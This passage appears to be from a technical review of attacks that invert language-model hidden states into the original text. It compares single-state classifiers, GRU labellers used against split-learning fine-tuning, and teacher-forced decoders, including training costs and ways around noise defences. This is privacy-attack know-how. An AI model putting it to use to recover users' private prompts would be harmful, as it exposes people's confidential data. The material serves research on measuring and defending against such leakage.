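The decoder has two layers and a width of 256. For each layer, a separate matrix maps the 925 entries to 256, and layer normalization then gives ẑ₁ for layer 1 and ẑ₂ for layer 2. Layer 1 computes keys and values for ẑ₁ as well as for the words written so far, so each attention head spreads its weights over ẑ₁, x₁, …, xₜ. Layer 2 does the same with ẑ₂.

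These vectors resemble pseudo-tokens, but a pseudo-token enters at the first layer and changes in every layer, so later layers receive only an altered version. *InversionView* instead gives each layer a version made directly from the processed state. This version has a key and a value but no query, so it doesn't gather information from other positions and the layer doesn't update it. Because the decoder's own layers need no changes, Huang and colleagues could use GPT-2 Medium, an already trained 24-layer model, as the decoder for a harder task.

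They also tried feeding in the same processed vector by cross-attention, through new attention layers like those in an encoder–decoder. In these layers, each word could attend to the vector or to a blank one. Attention weights always add up to one, so without the blank vector, the processed vector would have a weight of 1 at every step and the decoder could never ignore it. In the main design, the decoder can attend to the words already written instead.

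Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two designs. Of the experiments covered here, theirs comes closest to varying only the connection, though the cross-attention version also had more layers to train. The trial was preliminary and reported without figures, and they note that they didn't search thoroughly for the best design. More importantly, both versions worked from a single vector, while cross-attention is most useful for finding the right state among many. The result therefore gives little guidance for all-states inversion.

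### T5-Base against Llama on single states

Li and colleagues' one-state experiments are the most direct comparison between an encoder–decoder and a decoder-only model. On Llama's states, T5-Base, with only about 220 million parameters, had about twice the BLEU score of Llama-3.1-8B. The outputs also differ in character. Given the state for "released in the United States on May 2, 2003," T5-Base changed only the month and day, to September 23, while Llama returned "Released: September 14, 2004, in the United States." For the fragment about Pizza Hut Park, T5-Base wrote "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", while Llama wrote a full sentence about Toyota Center and 2007.

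In these two examples, T5-Base kept the form of the fragment and the year but got the other details wrong. Llama kept only the general event and rephrased it. Rephrasing lowers Llama's BLEU score even when it preserves the meaning. This may be why T5-Base's lead was less consistent when a reader had to answer questions from the recovered texts.

Li and colleagues suggest that the encoder–decoder design may explain T5-Base's advantage, but the two models also differed in size and training. Llama was trained with LoRA, while the T5-Base inverter ran on the Vec2Text code, which by default trains all of the model's weights. Both runs used a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 512 texts and an estimated 192 GPU-hours, but a smaller model can process more text in that time. T5-Base had not converged when its training stopped, so it might have scored higher with more training.

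The two decoders also received the hidden state differently. Llama took the raw state in a single position, with no adapter. Vec2Text uses a small trained network to expand its input vector into a sequence of pseudo-tokens, which then go through the T5 encoder. Li and colleagues changed the Vec2Text code only as much as they needed to, so their T5-Base inverter presumably kept this step.

Two other results suggest that these differences matter more than the encoder. On Ministral's states, T5-Base scored 4.38 and Ministral 3.49, so T5-Base's advantage nearly disappeared, even though the set-ups differed in much the same way. In *Rep2Text*, the decoder-only Llama had an adapter and several pseudo-tokens, and it roughly matched Vec2Text on word overlap and came within two points on BLEU. That comparison used different texts and a different decoder-training method, so it can't settle the question.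 A fairer test would give Llama and T5-Base the same adapter and number of pseudo-tokens, and train both fully on the same texts.

### The effect of decoder size

T5-Base did better than a model more than 30 times its size, so a larger decoder does not guarantee a better inverter. *Rep2Text* offers a cleaner comparison between two frozen Llama decoders, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Both reconstructed 16-token texts, each from a single layer-10 state. The score for names is GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how well the recovered text preserves people, places and other entities.

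| Target model | Decoder | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

The single-word scores are the same to two decimal places. On word pairs, the larger decoder scored slightly higher for Mistral's states and slightly lower for Llama-3.2-3B's. ROUGE-2 scores for individual texts have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so each average over the 1,000 test texts has an uncertainty of just under 0.01, and differences of 0.02 are hard to tell from chance. The larger decoder scored 0.02 higher on names for both models' states, which may be a small real advantage, as a larger model has learned more names.

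The last two rows also show that the decoder doesn't have to be a copy of the target model. Llama-3.2-3B had no advantage in decoding its own states, apart from the doubtful difference on ROUGE-2. Raw insertion depends on the decoder and target sharing weights, but this seems to matter little when an adapter translates the states.

Changing the decoder in these experiments also changes the adapter. Llama-3.2-3B uses vectors of 3,072 entries, while Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B use 4,096. For Mistral's states, the skip path is therefore the identity with the 8-billion-parameter decoder and a trained matrix with the smaller one. The reverse is true for Llama-3.2-3B's states. The adapter for the larger decoder also has more weights, because its pseudo-tokens are longer. Since the scores hardly changed, these differences seem to have had little effect, although opposite effects could have cancelled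 out.

The scores may be similar because the hard part of one-state inversion is finding suitable pseudo-tokens, and neither decoder can recover a detail that the adapter failed to pass on. This would also explain why decoders of up to 72 billion parameters did no better in *Rep2Text*'s wider comparison. However, all of these decoders were frozen, and each received only one state. A larger decoder might help more if its weights were also trained, or if it received a state for every token and had a long text to reconstruct.

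## Recovering each token separately

The decoders in the previous section write a text from left to right. An inverter with a hidden state for every token can instead assign one vocabulary item to each state. This is per-position decoding, and it takes two forms. A single-state classifier looks at one vector at a time and computes

p(tᵢ | h(i, ℓ)).

For "It is in the spirit", its choice at position 5 depends only on the fifth vector. A contextual labeller also reads other states and computes

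p(tᵢ | h(1, ℓ), …, h(n, ℓ)),

although some designs read only the states up to position i. It can draw on the vector at "the" when it labels "spirit". It still doesn't use its own earlier answers, so a wrong label at position 4 has no effect on position 5.

### How much of a state comes from its own token

The word "the" can follow almost any text, and each preceding text gives it a different hidden state. A single-state classifier can succeed only if these states resemble one another more than they resemble the states of other tokens. Luo and colleagues argue that they do. They write the state as

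h(i) = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where g is a large part that depends on the token at that position and ε is a small shift that depends on the tokens before it.

To test this, they ran "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and the same sentence with "cat" in place of "dog" through GPT-2 and a small 16-layer Llama-3.2 model. At each position, they summed the absolute differences between the entries of the two layer-1 states. The states at the first three positions must be identical because attention is causal. The distance was large at position 4, where the words differ, and much smaller at positions 5 to 8, where the words are the same but follow a different animal.

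This is a mild test because "dog" and "cat" are similar words, so swapping them probably disturbs the later states less than most swaps would, and because layer 1 has mixed the positions only once. Luo and colleagues therefore also looked at deeper layers. If their formula holds, the states of one token should form a cluster, and the preceding text should only determine where in the cluster each state falls. They collected states of "the", "and", "one" and "which" from Wikipedia text and plotted them along the two directions in which they varied most. After both layer 6 and layer 16, the states formed separate clusters with wide gaps between them. The four words occur in very varied contexts, which makes them a good test of the preceding text's influence. But they are also quite unlike one another, so the plots don't show whether similar words such as "journalist" and "correspondent" would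 separate as well.

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a token's identity takes up little of the state. The researchers used a trained matrix to shrink the 4,096-entry states after layer 6 of Llama-2-7B, then ran an inverter on the shrunken states. They scored its output with ROUGE-L, an F1 score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The inverter still scored about 40 out of 100 with only 32 entries, and over 60 with 128. They also expanded the shrunken states to full size and passed them through the rest of the model. As the number of entries grew, the model's own predictions recovered more slowly than the inverter's score.

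### Training the classifier

Luo and colleagues' classifier is a six-layer feed-forward network that takes in one hidden state and outputs a score for every vocabulary item. Between its layers, it uses layer normalization and ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. They train it on hidden states, each paired with the token at its position, for six passes through the data.

Luo and colleagues write the training loss only in general form. The usual choice for a classifier is cross-entropy, which for one pair is

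−log p(tᵢ | h(i, ℓ)).

A probability of 0.99 on the true token gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

They found that about 200 occurrences of each token were enough to train an accurate classifier. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5, which has a vocabulary of 32,064, that would be 6.4 million tokens, but they estimate about 2.4 million for this attack, an average of 75 per vocabulary item. Common words make up much of any English text, so most items must have had far fewer than 200 examples. The shortage hardly affects token accuracy, because rare items are also rare in the test texts, but it could matter more to an attacker who wants to recover an unusual surname.

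Luo and colleagues tested the classifier on Phi-3.5, Llama-3.2, GPT-2 and BERT, and it recovered more than 90% of tokens at every layer they tried. The texts were Wikipedia articles, questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In each case, the classifier was trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset. They also provide a separate method for tokens that never occur in training.

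Accuracy fell with depth in all four models. The table below shows the figures for a 36-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The last column applies the formula pⁿ to a 26-token text, assuming independent errors.

| State taken after layer | Token accuracy | Expected exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | about 92% |
| 19 | 99.1% | about 79% |
| 36 | 94.1% | about 21% |

The classifier did best on BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. Luo and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, which hides some input tokens and trains the model to predict them. This encourages BERT to keep its states distinct by token, whereas GPT-2 and Llama use their last states mainly to predict the next token.

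The largest model they attacked had under 4 billion parameters. They also saw clusters in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and expect the attack to work there, but they did not test this.

### The case against transformer inverters

Luo and colleagues designed the classifier as an alternative to transformer inverters, which they consider expensive to train and fragile in use.

Part of their argument is that a transformer needs a lot of data and computing power to learn long texts, and they cite an earlier inverter limited to about 15 tokens. The classifier treats a 1,000-token prompt as 1,000 separate problems. Their claim about length is too strong for transformers in general, because the T5-based inverter of Dong and colleagues handled prompts averaging 89 tokens, although much less accurately than shorter ones.

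In another experiment, Luo and colleagues placed "which" at random positions in an 800-token text and plotted its layer-1 states in GPT-2. The word's position strongly affected the shape of the cluster. Some effect is expected, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each word embedding. An attacker who wants to read long prompts should therefore train the classifier on states from late positions as well as early ones.

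They also argue that errors do not spread. This is true by construction, because each label comes from a vector that the other labels cannot change. They show that when a transformer generates text left to right, one wrong word can lead to others. But recovering each label separately also prevents correct labels from helping with a difficult one.

The claim about cost is the easiest to accept, because the classifier has no attention layers and Luo and colleagues estimate that the 2.4 million training tokens would cost about $6 at the price OpenAI then charged for GPT-4o input. But the attacker must know which token produced which state. A coordinator could obscure this by shuffling prompts of equal length from different users, though Luo and colleagues note that shuffling would not work well where participants control the model's inputs directly.

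Their numerical comparison is between the classifier with the remedy for unseen tokens and two transformer inverters designed for sentence embeddings, Vec2Text and B-SEI. They trained the classifier on Wikipedia text and tested it on prompts containing names, dates and other personal details. The table gives token accuracy on Llama-3.2.

| State taken after layer | Classifier | Vec2Text | B-SEI |
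|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 32% | 19% |
| 9 | 89% | 26% | 15% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 14% |

One prompt asked for the day of the week on 7 November 1960. From the last layer, the classifier recovered the date exactly, while Vec2Text produced a question about the calendar with the date January 1, 2020.

The gap is large, but it doesn't show that transformers are worse at this task. Vec2Text was built to invert a single vector for a whole text. If Luo and colleagues kept that input, the table mostly compares one-state inversion with all-states inversion, and the date error is typical of one-state inversion. Token accuracy also penalizes dropped words heavily, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the classifier also led on a measure of overall meaning, by 0.97 to 0.60 after layer 1. Li and colleagues reached 95 BLEU with a transformer that received all the states, so a transformer can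 be very accurate with that input.

### Overlapping clusters and likely words

In the plots of Luo and colleagues, the clusters spread out and begin to overlap in later layers. They argue that a plot shows only two dimensions, while the classifier can use all 3,072 dimensions of a Phi-3.5 state. Their results support this. When they matched each state to the nearest labelled state, with one labelled state per token, they identified 11% of GPT-2's tokens at layer 30. The trained classifier identified 98% at layer 32. The classifier had far more examples, so the shape of the clusters doesn't explain the whole gap, but a classifier can clearly separate tokens that the nearest-state method mixes up.

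They also tested what else the late states contain by applying Phi-3.5's own output layer, which normally scores candidates for the next token, to states from different depths.

| State taken after layer | Matches the current token | Matches the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 17 | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 0.7% | 44.3% |

By the last layer, the hidden state at a token such as "the" largely serves to predict the next token. A classifier trained to identify the current token from that state still succeeds more than 90% of the time. Low accuracy from the output layer therefore isn't evidence that the state has lost the current token.

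For texts like those in training, these results resolve most of the concern about overlap, but GPT-2's error rate still rises from 3 tokens in 1,000 after layer 1 to 59 in 1,000 after the last layer. Context could help correct some of the remaining errors. From last-layer states, the Llama-3.2 classifier turned "why did you leave?" into "why did you off?", and the GPT-2 classifier returned "why when you outside?" A reader would notice both errors. The Phi-3.5 classifier got only part of a word wrong, producing "endorsations" for "endorsements". But grammar would not reveal that the Llama-3.2 classifier replaced "correspondent" with "journalist", because both words fit the sentence.

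A single-state classifier learns how often each token occurs overall, but not how likely it is after particular words. Suppose it gives "letter" a probability of 0.6 and "spirit" 0.4 at the end of "It is in the …". A rough correction multiplies each probability by

p(t | earlier words) / p(t),

which measures how much more likely the token is in this context than in text generally. If the ratio is 6 for "spirit" and 2 for "letter", the products are 2.4 and 1.2. "Spirit" now leads with a probability of two-thirds.

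The correction can also introduce errors, because an inverter that relies too much on likely wording may replace an unusual token with a common one. Names, codes and Midjourney prompts contain sequences that few language models would predict. When the state already identifies the token clearly, the classifier loses little by ignoring context and avoids these errors.

Earlier words also provide information about the state itself, because they determine the shift ε in Luo and colleagues' formula. An inverter that could estimate ε could subtract it and compare the remainder with g for each candidate token. This would help even with "journalist" and "correspondent", where knowing the likely wording isn't enough to choose between them. A single-state classifier has to allow for every shift that might occur.

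### Reading neighbouring states

A contextual labeller can use this information without feeding back its own predictions. Chen and colleagues built one as the first stage of BiSR, an attack on split learning, in which a client and a server fine-tune a model together. The client holds the first and last layers and its private texts, and the server holds the layers between. The attacker is the server, which has the model's original weights, so it can run public texts through the original first layers and train an inverter on the resulting states. It then applies the inverter to the states the client sends during fine-tuning. A later stage of BiSR refines the recovered text by optimization.

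The inverter is a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, with one layer. A GRU reads the states in order and keeps a running memory vector, which has 256 entries here. Write hᵢ for the hidden state at position i and sᵢ for the memory after reading it. Leaving out constant terms, a standard GRU computes

z = σ(W_z · hᵢ + U_z · sᵢ₋₁)

r = σ(W_r · hᵢ + U_r · sᵢ₋₁)

c = tanh(W · hᵢ + U · (r ⊙ sᵢ₋₁))

sᵢ = (1 − z) ⊙ sᵢ₋₁ + z ⊙ c,

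where σ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1, tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate z decides how much of the memory to replace, and r decides how much of the old memory goes into the replacement c. An output layer turns sᵢ into a score for every vocabulary item, and training minimizes cross-entropy.

The label for "spirit" can therefore draw on all five states of "It is in the spirit", and the label for "in" on the first three. This is per-position decoding because the memory carries forward hidden-state content, not the chosen tokens. The GRU is also small. For Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096-entry states and a vocabulary of 32,000, it needs about 11.5 million weights, including a single output matrix, or a twentieth of T5-Base.

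A decoder can read neighbouring states without relying on them heavily. Chen and colleagues used gradients to measure how much each input state contributed to each output. In their example, the GRU depended mainly on the state at the current position and the few before it. They conclude that it works mostly from individual tokens' states and makes little use of the relations between them. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that a token dominates its own state.

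They also compared five inverters on layer-6 hidden states from the chat-tuned Llama-2-7B. They trained all five on news articles and tested them on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Inverter | States it can read at position i | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | The state at i | 77.2 |
| One self-attention layer | The state at i and others | 76.3 |
| LSTM | States up to i | 80.7 |
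| Bidirectional GRU | All states | 82.9 |
| GRU | States up to i | 83.5 |

An LSTM is a recurrent network like a GRU but with more gates. A linear map multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to get the vocabulary scores. Even this gets most of the text right, so the token is evidently easy to recover from the hidden state at layer 6.

The GRU's six-point lead over the linear map may not come from context alone, because the GRU also has nonlinear steps that the linear map lacks. A fair test would include a nonlinear single-state classifier like that of Luo and colleagues. The self-attention layer could also read neighbouring states, but it did no better than the linear map. The bidirectional GRU, which adds the later states, did no better than the one-directional GRU. Later states do contain traces of the current token, but at this depth they seem to have helped the GRU little.

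The training text affected the scores more than the choice of inverter. When Chen and colleagues trained the GRU on PIQA itself, its ROUGE-L rose to 95. The news-trained GRU scored 96 on Wikipedia text and 65 on programming tasks. It also scored 96 on just the names, dates and similar sensitive details in news articles, so an inverter with a high overall score can also recover the words an attacker wants most.

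Chen and colleagues found less leakage from BERT than from GPT-style models, while Luo and colleagues found more. Both used BERT's larger version, but the GRU trained only on PIQA's small validation set and attacked a BERT that had been fine-tuned to choose between two answers. Either difference could have lowered the GRU's score. The disagreement makes it hard to say in general which type of target model is easier to invert.

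A contextual labeller has more errors to correct when a defence adds noise. One defence that Chen and colleagues tested adds noise to each word embedding, then replaces the result with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. If the noise turns "spirit" into "ghost", the target model processes "ghost" and produces a state for the wrong word at that position. The inverter can recover "spirit" only by learning which substitutions are common or by using the surrounding text.

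Against this defence, Chen and colleagues combined several GRUs, each trained at a different noise level, using a small network that weights each one. With the weakest noise, the combination scored 81 on ROUGE-L, compared with 75 for a GRU trained on clean states. With the strongest, the scores were 52 and 28, although noise at that level also ruined the target model's own predictions. They credit the gain to training on noisy states. Context may have contributed, but they did not test this by comparing the GRUs with single-state classifiers trained on the same noise.

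BiSR is still a common reference point. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a stronger attack than those that use only hidden states or only gradients. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several learned inverters of hidden states but marks only BiSR's as designed for or tested on large language models. The others come from conventional split learning, and Liu and colleagues suggest only that the ideas behind them could transfer.

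The comparison of five inverters covers only layer 6, where a token's own state is easy to read. Neighbouring states could be more useful in late layers, where a single-state classifier makes most of its errors. The final-layer state at "the" contains the target model's prediction for the next token, and in the test on Phi-3.5, the model's top choice was right 44% of the time. A contextual labeller could get a good guess from this state, without needing a language model of its own, and combine it with the state at "spirit".

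## Generating the whole text with teacher forcing

A contextual labeller reads neighbouring states but picks each token independently of the others. If the states leave it unsure between "in the spirit" and "on the table", it can return "in the table", a mix of the two. An autoregressive decoder avoids such mixtures because each choice depends on the earlier ones, but this also means it conditions later tokens on any mistakes it has made.

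### The probability of a text and the loss

Write H for the hidden states that the inverter receives, whether one or many. An autoregressive decoder gives a text the probability

p(t₁, …, tₙ | H) = p(t₁ | H) · p(t₂ | H, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | H, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Every probability distribution over texts factors this way, so the formula does not restrict how the tokens can depend on one another. Per-position decoding instead multiplies terms p(tᵢ | H), which treats the tokens as independent given the states. An autoregressive decoder usually also predicts an end marker after the last token, which stops generation.

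Training adjusts the parameters to make the true texts as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which training then minimizes:

L = −log p(t₁ | H) − log p(t₂ | H, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | H, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Each term is the cross-entropy for one token, as when training a single-state classifier, but the prediction is also conditioned on the preceding tokens. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) gives the same loss for an inverter of a single sentence embedding and credits teacher forcing to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), which introduced Vec2Text, notes that generating satisfactory text directly this way is known to be difficult.

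### One training step and one decoding step

Suppose the training text is "It is in the spirit", and the decoder currently gives the true tokens these probabilities:

| True token | Preceding tokens in training | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | none | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| is | It | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| in | It is | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| the | It is in | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| spirit | It is in the | 0.7 | 0.36 |

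The total loss is about 1.7. More than half of it comes from "in", because the decoder gives "on" a probability of 0.5. The training step raises the probability of "in" after "It is". The mistake doesn't affect the next row, because teacher forcing supplies "in" regardless of the decoder's prediction.

In use, the decoder starts with only the hidden states. It writes "It", then "is", then "on", because "on" has probability 0.5 and the alternative has 0.4. It must then continue "It is on", a beginning that training never paired with these states. The next word is still likely to be "the", but the decoder might then give "table" a probability of 0.6 and "spirit" 0.3, and so write "It is on the table".

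Given the true preceding tokens, the decoder's top choice is correct at four of the five positions, or 80%. When it generates the text from its own earlier tokens instead, it is correct at three, or 60%. The 80% figure includes the error at "in" but not the later error it caused.

How much this matters depends on how well the decoder recovers. Let a be the probability of a right token after a right one, and b the probability of a right token after a wrong one. If only the latest token matters, the long-run accuracy c satisfies

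c = c · a + (1 − c) · b, so c = b / (1 − a + b).

True-prefix accuracy is a, whatever the value of b. With a at 95%:

| Right after a wrong token (b) | Accuracy in use (c) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 17% |

A decoder that recovers half the time loses only four points, while one that almost never recovers loses most of the text.

Teacher forcing is popular despite this mismatch because it makes training fast. The decoder's causal mask lets it compute all five predictions in one pass, whereas generating the text takes five passes in sequence. Teacher forcing also gives every prediction a clear target. If the decoder were trained on its own output and had written "on", "the spirit" may no longer be the best continuation to teach it.

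### *Rep2Text*'s training recipe

*Rep2Text* trains its one-state inverter with teacher forcing and a softened version of the loss. Plain cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the true token approaches 1, which encourages overconfidence. *Rep2Text* sets the target probability of vocabulary item v at position i to

q(v) = (1 − ε) · [v = tᵢ] + ε / V,

where the bracket equals 1 for the true token and 0 for any other, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The loss at each position is the sum of −q(v) · log p(v) over the vocabulary, and training minimizes its average over the text.

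With ε at 0.075 and Llama-3's vocabulary, the target is 0.925 for the true token and about 6 in 10 million for each other token. Raising the true token's probability from 0.925 to 0.999 now increases the loss. The lowest possible loss is about 1.15, not zero. *Rep2Text* uses this smoothing to help the inverter generalize to hidden states outside its training data.

*Rep2Text* used these settings for its adapter-only stage and for the later joint stage with LoRA:

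| | Adapter only | Adapter and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages | 640,000 | 960,000 more |
| Peak learning rate, adapter | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Peak learning rate, LoRA | none | 0.0002 |
| Time on two A100 GPUs | 7 hours | 12 hours more |

These settings are for Llama decoders. Training makes three passes through the data (five for Qwen decoders), and *Rep2Text* found that longer training helped only marginally. With batches of 1,024 passages, the adapter-only stage takes about 1,875 updates. The learning rate rises over the first 15% of updates and then falls along a cosine curve. To limit overfitting, training sets a random tenth of the adapter's intermediate values to zero at each step and applies a weight decay of 0.01, which pulls the weights slightly toward zero.

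Training the decoder as well added 0.03 to ROUGE-1, 0.05 to ROUGE-2 and 0.04 to ROUGE-L. The larger gain on word pairs might mean the decoder became better at combining the state with the previous word, but the extra passages could also explain it.

Training the adapter before the decoder may have an advantage that *Rep2Text* does not discuss. A new adapter produces pseudo-tokens that mean nothing to the decoder, while teacher forcing always supplies the correct preceding words. A decoder trained from the start could therefore learn to ignore the pseudo-tokens. If the decoder is frozen, training can lower the loss only by improving the pseudo-tokens.

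### Preceding words as a shortcut

Even a trained adapter may learn little from tokens that are easy to predict from the preceding words. In the phrase "Best Foreign Language Film", from a passage in *Rep2Text*, a language model can predict "Film" from the three words before it. The gradient of the plain loss with respect to a token's score is p(v) − q(v), the predicted probability minus the target probability. If the preceding words already give the true token a probability of 0.99, the adapter gets almost no error signal from that position. Openings, names and numbers provide a stronger signal because the preceding words don't determine them.

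A decoder could therefore reach a fairly low loss by using the hidden state to get the topic and the true preceding words to predict most of the rest. At inference, it would have its own preceding words instead of the true ones, and its text could be plausible but only loosely related to the state.

*Rep2Text* trained one inverter on matching hidden states and another, as a control, on unrelated ones. Both were given the true preceding words of their target texts during training. The training loss was 1.329 with matching states and 3.078 with unrelated ones, so the decoder clearly used the state even when it had the true preceding words. These losses are probably plain cross-entropy, since a smoothed loss of 1.329 would be very close to the minimum and imply far better predictions than the recovered texts suggest. If so, the true token typically had a probability of about 26% with the matching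 state and 5% with an unrelated one.

An average over all tokens can't show whether the state contributed names and numbers or mainly the topic. *Rep2Text* also trained an inverter to write the words in reverse order, which makes a decoder's knowledge of ordinary wording much less useful. This inverter did worse than one trained on the normal order but still recovered part of the text. This is further evidence that the decoder uses the state for more than choosing among likely continuations.

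When the decoder cannot interpret a state, it can still fall back on the patterns of its training text. *Rep2Text* retrained Vec2Text on Wikipedia passages and then gave it the state for a note about a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods, fatigue and dark spots on her skin. The output contained nothing from the note and read like a Wikipedia biography, describing a man who "was born in New York City and died in New York City".

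### How far errors spread

Luo and colleagues use one example as the basis for their claim that errors spread. They trained three transformer inverters on the same data with the same settings but different starting weights. The inverters' design follows the earlier short-text inverter they cite. Each inverter received the first three tokens of a prompt, "ash thorp octane", and had to recover the rest.

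| | Text after "ash thorp octane" |
|---|---|
| True prompt | photo real organic line 3d glowing |
| Inverter A | picture Octane: The 3d Story |
| Inverter B | photo 3d photo light |
| Inverter C | book is real at the University |

Luo and colleagues note that "picture" led to "Story" and "book" to "University", and suggest that the first recovered token may influence the later ones. This is plausible, since both outputs drift from a list of keywords toward ordinary phrases. But the three inverters have different weights, so they might have produced different endings even after the same first word.

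Inverter B is a problem for the argument because it got "photo" right and still failed on the next word, so a wrong start can't explain its later errors. Inverters A and C started wrongly but each recovered a later word of the prompt ("3d" and "real", respectively), so a wrong first word did not entirely stop them from using the hidden states.

A better test would use a single inverter and force it to continue from "photo", "picture" and "book" in turn. If it recovered more of the remaining words after "photo", the difference would measure how much a wrong start reduces accuracy. Repeating this over many prompts would give an estimate of b. The example shows that left-to-right inverters can produce unstable text on a difficult prompt, but not how often errors spread or how much they reduce accuracy.

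Outputs in *Rep2Text* suggest that errors spread mainly to words that have to agree with the mistake. One original passage began with the page title "Phil LaMarr" and then introduced Phillip LaMarr as an American actor and voice actor. The retrained Vec2Text wrote "David A. Smith" as the title and repeated that name in the next sentence, possibly because of the first error, but correctly continued with "is an American actor, voice actor".

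*Rep2Text*'s own inverter turned a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards into a list of "films submitted to the 80th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film". The opening was wrong, but the inverter recovered the name of the award. It then described "14 films, from 14 different countries", where the true number was 18. The two numbers match, as they would if the decoder had copied its own mistake. Both inverters received only one hidden state, so even a single state can be enough to bring the text back to the right subject after a wrong opening.

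A decoder with a hidden state for every token has much more information to help it recover from mistakes. If it writes "on" instead of "in", it can still read the states for "the" and "spirit", and their content can outweigh the misleading words it has already written.

Results from Dong and colleagues allow an indirect test of recovery. Suppose that the first error ruined every later token, so that b was zero, and that errors were equally likely at every position. If a share E of the texts came back without error, the expected share of right tokens would be about

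(1 − E) / (−log E).

This is the average fraction of a text before the first error. The table compares it with the token F1 of Dong and colleagues' T5 inverter. The mental-health questions are the 100 longest in their dataset. Their hidden states come from Llama-3.3-70B, and the other hidden states come from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Texts | Exact match | Predicted share of right tokens if no recovery | Reported F1 |
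|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 26 tokens on average | 61% | 79% | 97 |
| General prompts, 89 tokens on average | 13% | 43% | 66 |
| Long mental-health questions | 2% | 25% | 91 |

F1 was well above the prediction in every case. Some of the difference comes from common words, which count toward F1 even in a garbled passage, but they can hardly explain a gap of 66 points. Assuming that some texts are easy and others hard doesn't explain the gap either, because that lowers the predicted share further.

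The no-recovery account could still hold if most errors come late. If nearly every text went wrong only in its last tenth, exact match would be close to zero and F1 would still be about 90, so the scores alone can't exclude this. They do show that an error early in a text does not usually ruin the rest. If it did, left-to-right decoding would be a poor choice for all-states inversion. Beam search can also delay the choice between tokens when the decoder gives them similar probabilities.

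### Missing sentences

Dong and colleagues' white-box searches leave visible noise in the recovered text, such as symbols and words from other languages. One search turned the date 2/2/2017 into "två017", which starts with the Swedish word for "two". Their trained inverter produces no such noise, but it sometimes omits whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of the text.

If the decoder omits text from the middle but continues correctly afterward, it has recovered from a large error without spreading it to the rest of the text. But a missing sentence may be worse for an attacker than a garbled one. An attacker can often guess the meaning of a garbled phrase but can't recover a dosage from a missing sentence, and fluent text gives little sign of a gap.

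An attacker with one state per token can detect missing text by counting tokens. If 384 states arrived and the recovered text has only 300 tokens when split by the target model's tokenizer, about 84 tokens are missing, but the attacker can't tell from the count where they belong.

Token F1 treats omissions much like other errors. An inverter that copies two-thirds of a text perfectly and omits the rest has 100% precision, 67% recall and an F1 of 80%. An inverter that outputs a text of the right length with one word in five wrong also scores about 80%.

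Dong and colleagues do not say what causes the omissions, but left-to-right decoding allows two mistakes that would produce them. The decoder can write the end marker too early, which loses everything that follows. It can also attend to the wrong hidden state, because a T5 decoder has no fixed rule that links its tenth output token to the tenth hidden state. If a patient's message contains "I told him that" twice, the decoder may write the phrase once and continue from the second occurrence, skipping the text in between. Per-position decoding avoids both mistakes because it assigns exactly one token to each state.

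A limit on output length is an unlikely cause, since Dong and colleagues let the inverter generate up to 4,096 tokens. The limit on the length of training texts may matter more. On the 70-billion-parameter model's states, F1 for the mental-health questions rose from 56 to 91 when they raised this limit from 256 to 512 tokens. An inverter trained only on shorter texts may learn to stop too soon. But raising the limit to 1,024 lowered F1 slightly, and the best limit for the smaller Llama-3.1 was 256.

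### Training on the inverter's own texts

Several training methods reduce a decoder's dependence on the true prefix. Scheduled sampling replaces some of the true preceding tokens with the decoder's own predictions. Reinforcement learning lets the decoder write a whole text and rewards it based on the result. Masked diffusion drops the left-to-right order and trains the decoder to fill in randomly masked tokens from the visible ones.

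*Faithful Activation Verbalization* measures the effect of a method related to reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization (DPO). Its inverter reads the last token's state of a text of up to 64 tokens. It first trains with teacher forcing, then writes eight candidate texts for each training state. A score based on the candidates' content selects a preferred text z⁺ and a rejected text z⁻, and training minimizes

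−log σ(β · [log (π(z⁺ | h) / π₀(z⁺ | h)) − log (π(z⁻ | h) / π₀(z⁻ | h))]).

π is the probability under the inverter in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the round. The function σ is the one in the GRU's gates, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Each probability is still a product over tokens, but the preceding tokens are now ones that an inverter wrote. The process can then start again with new candidates.

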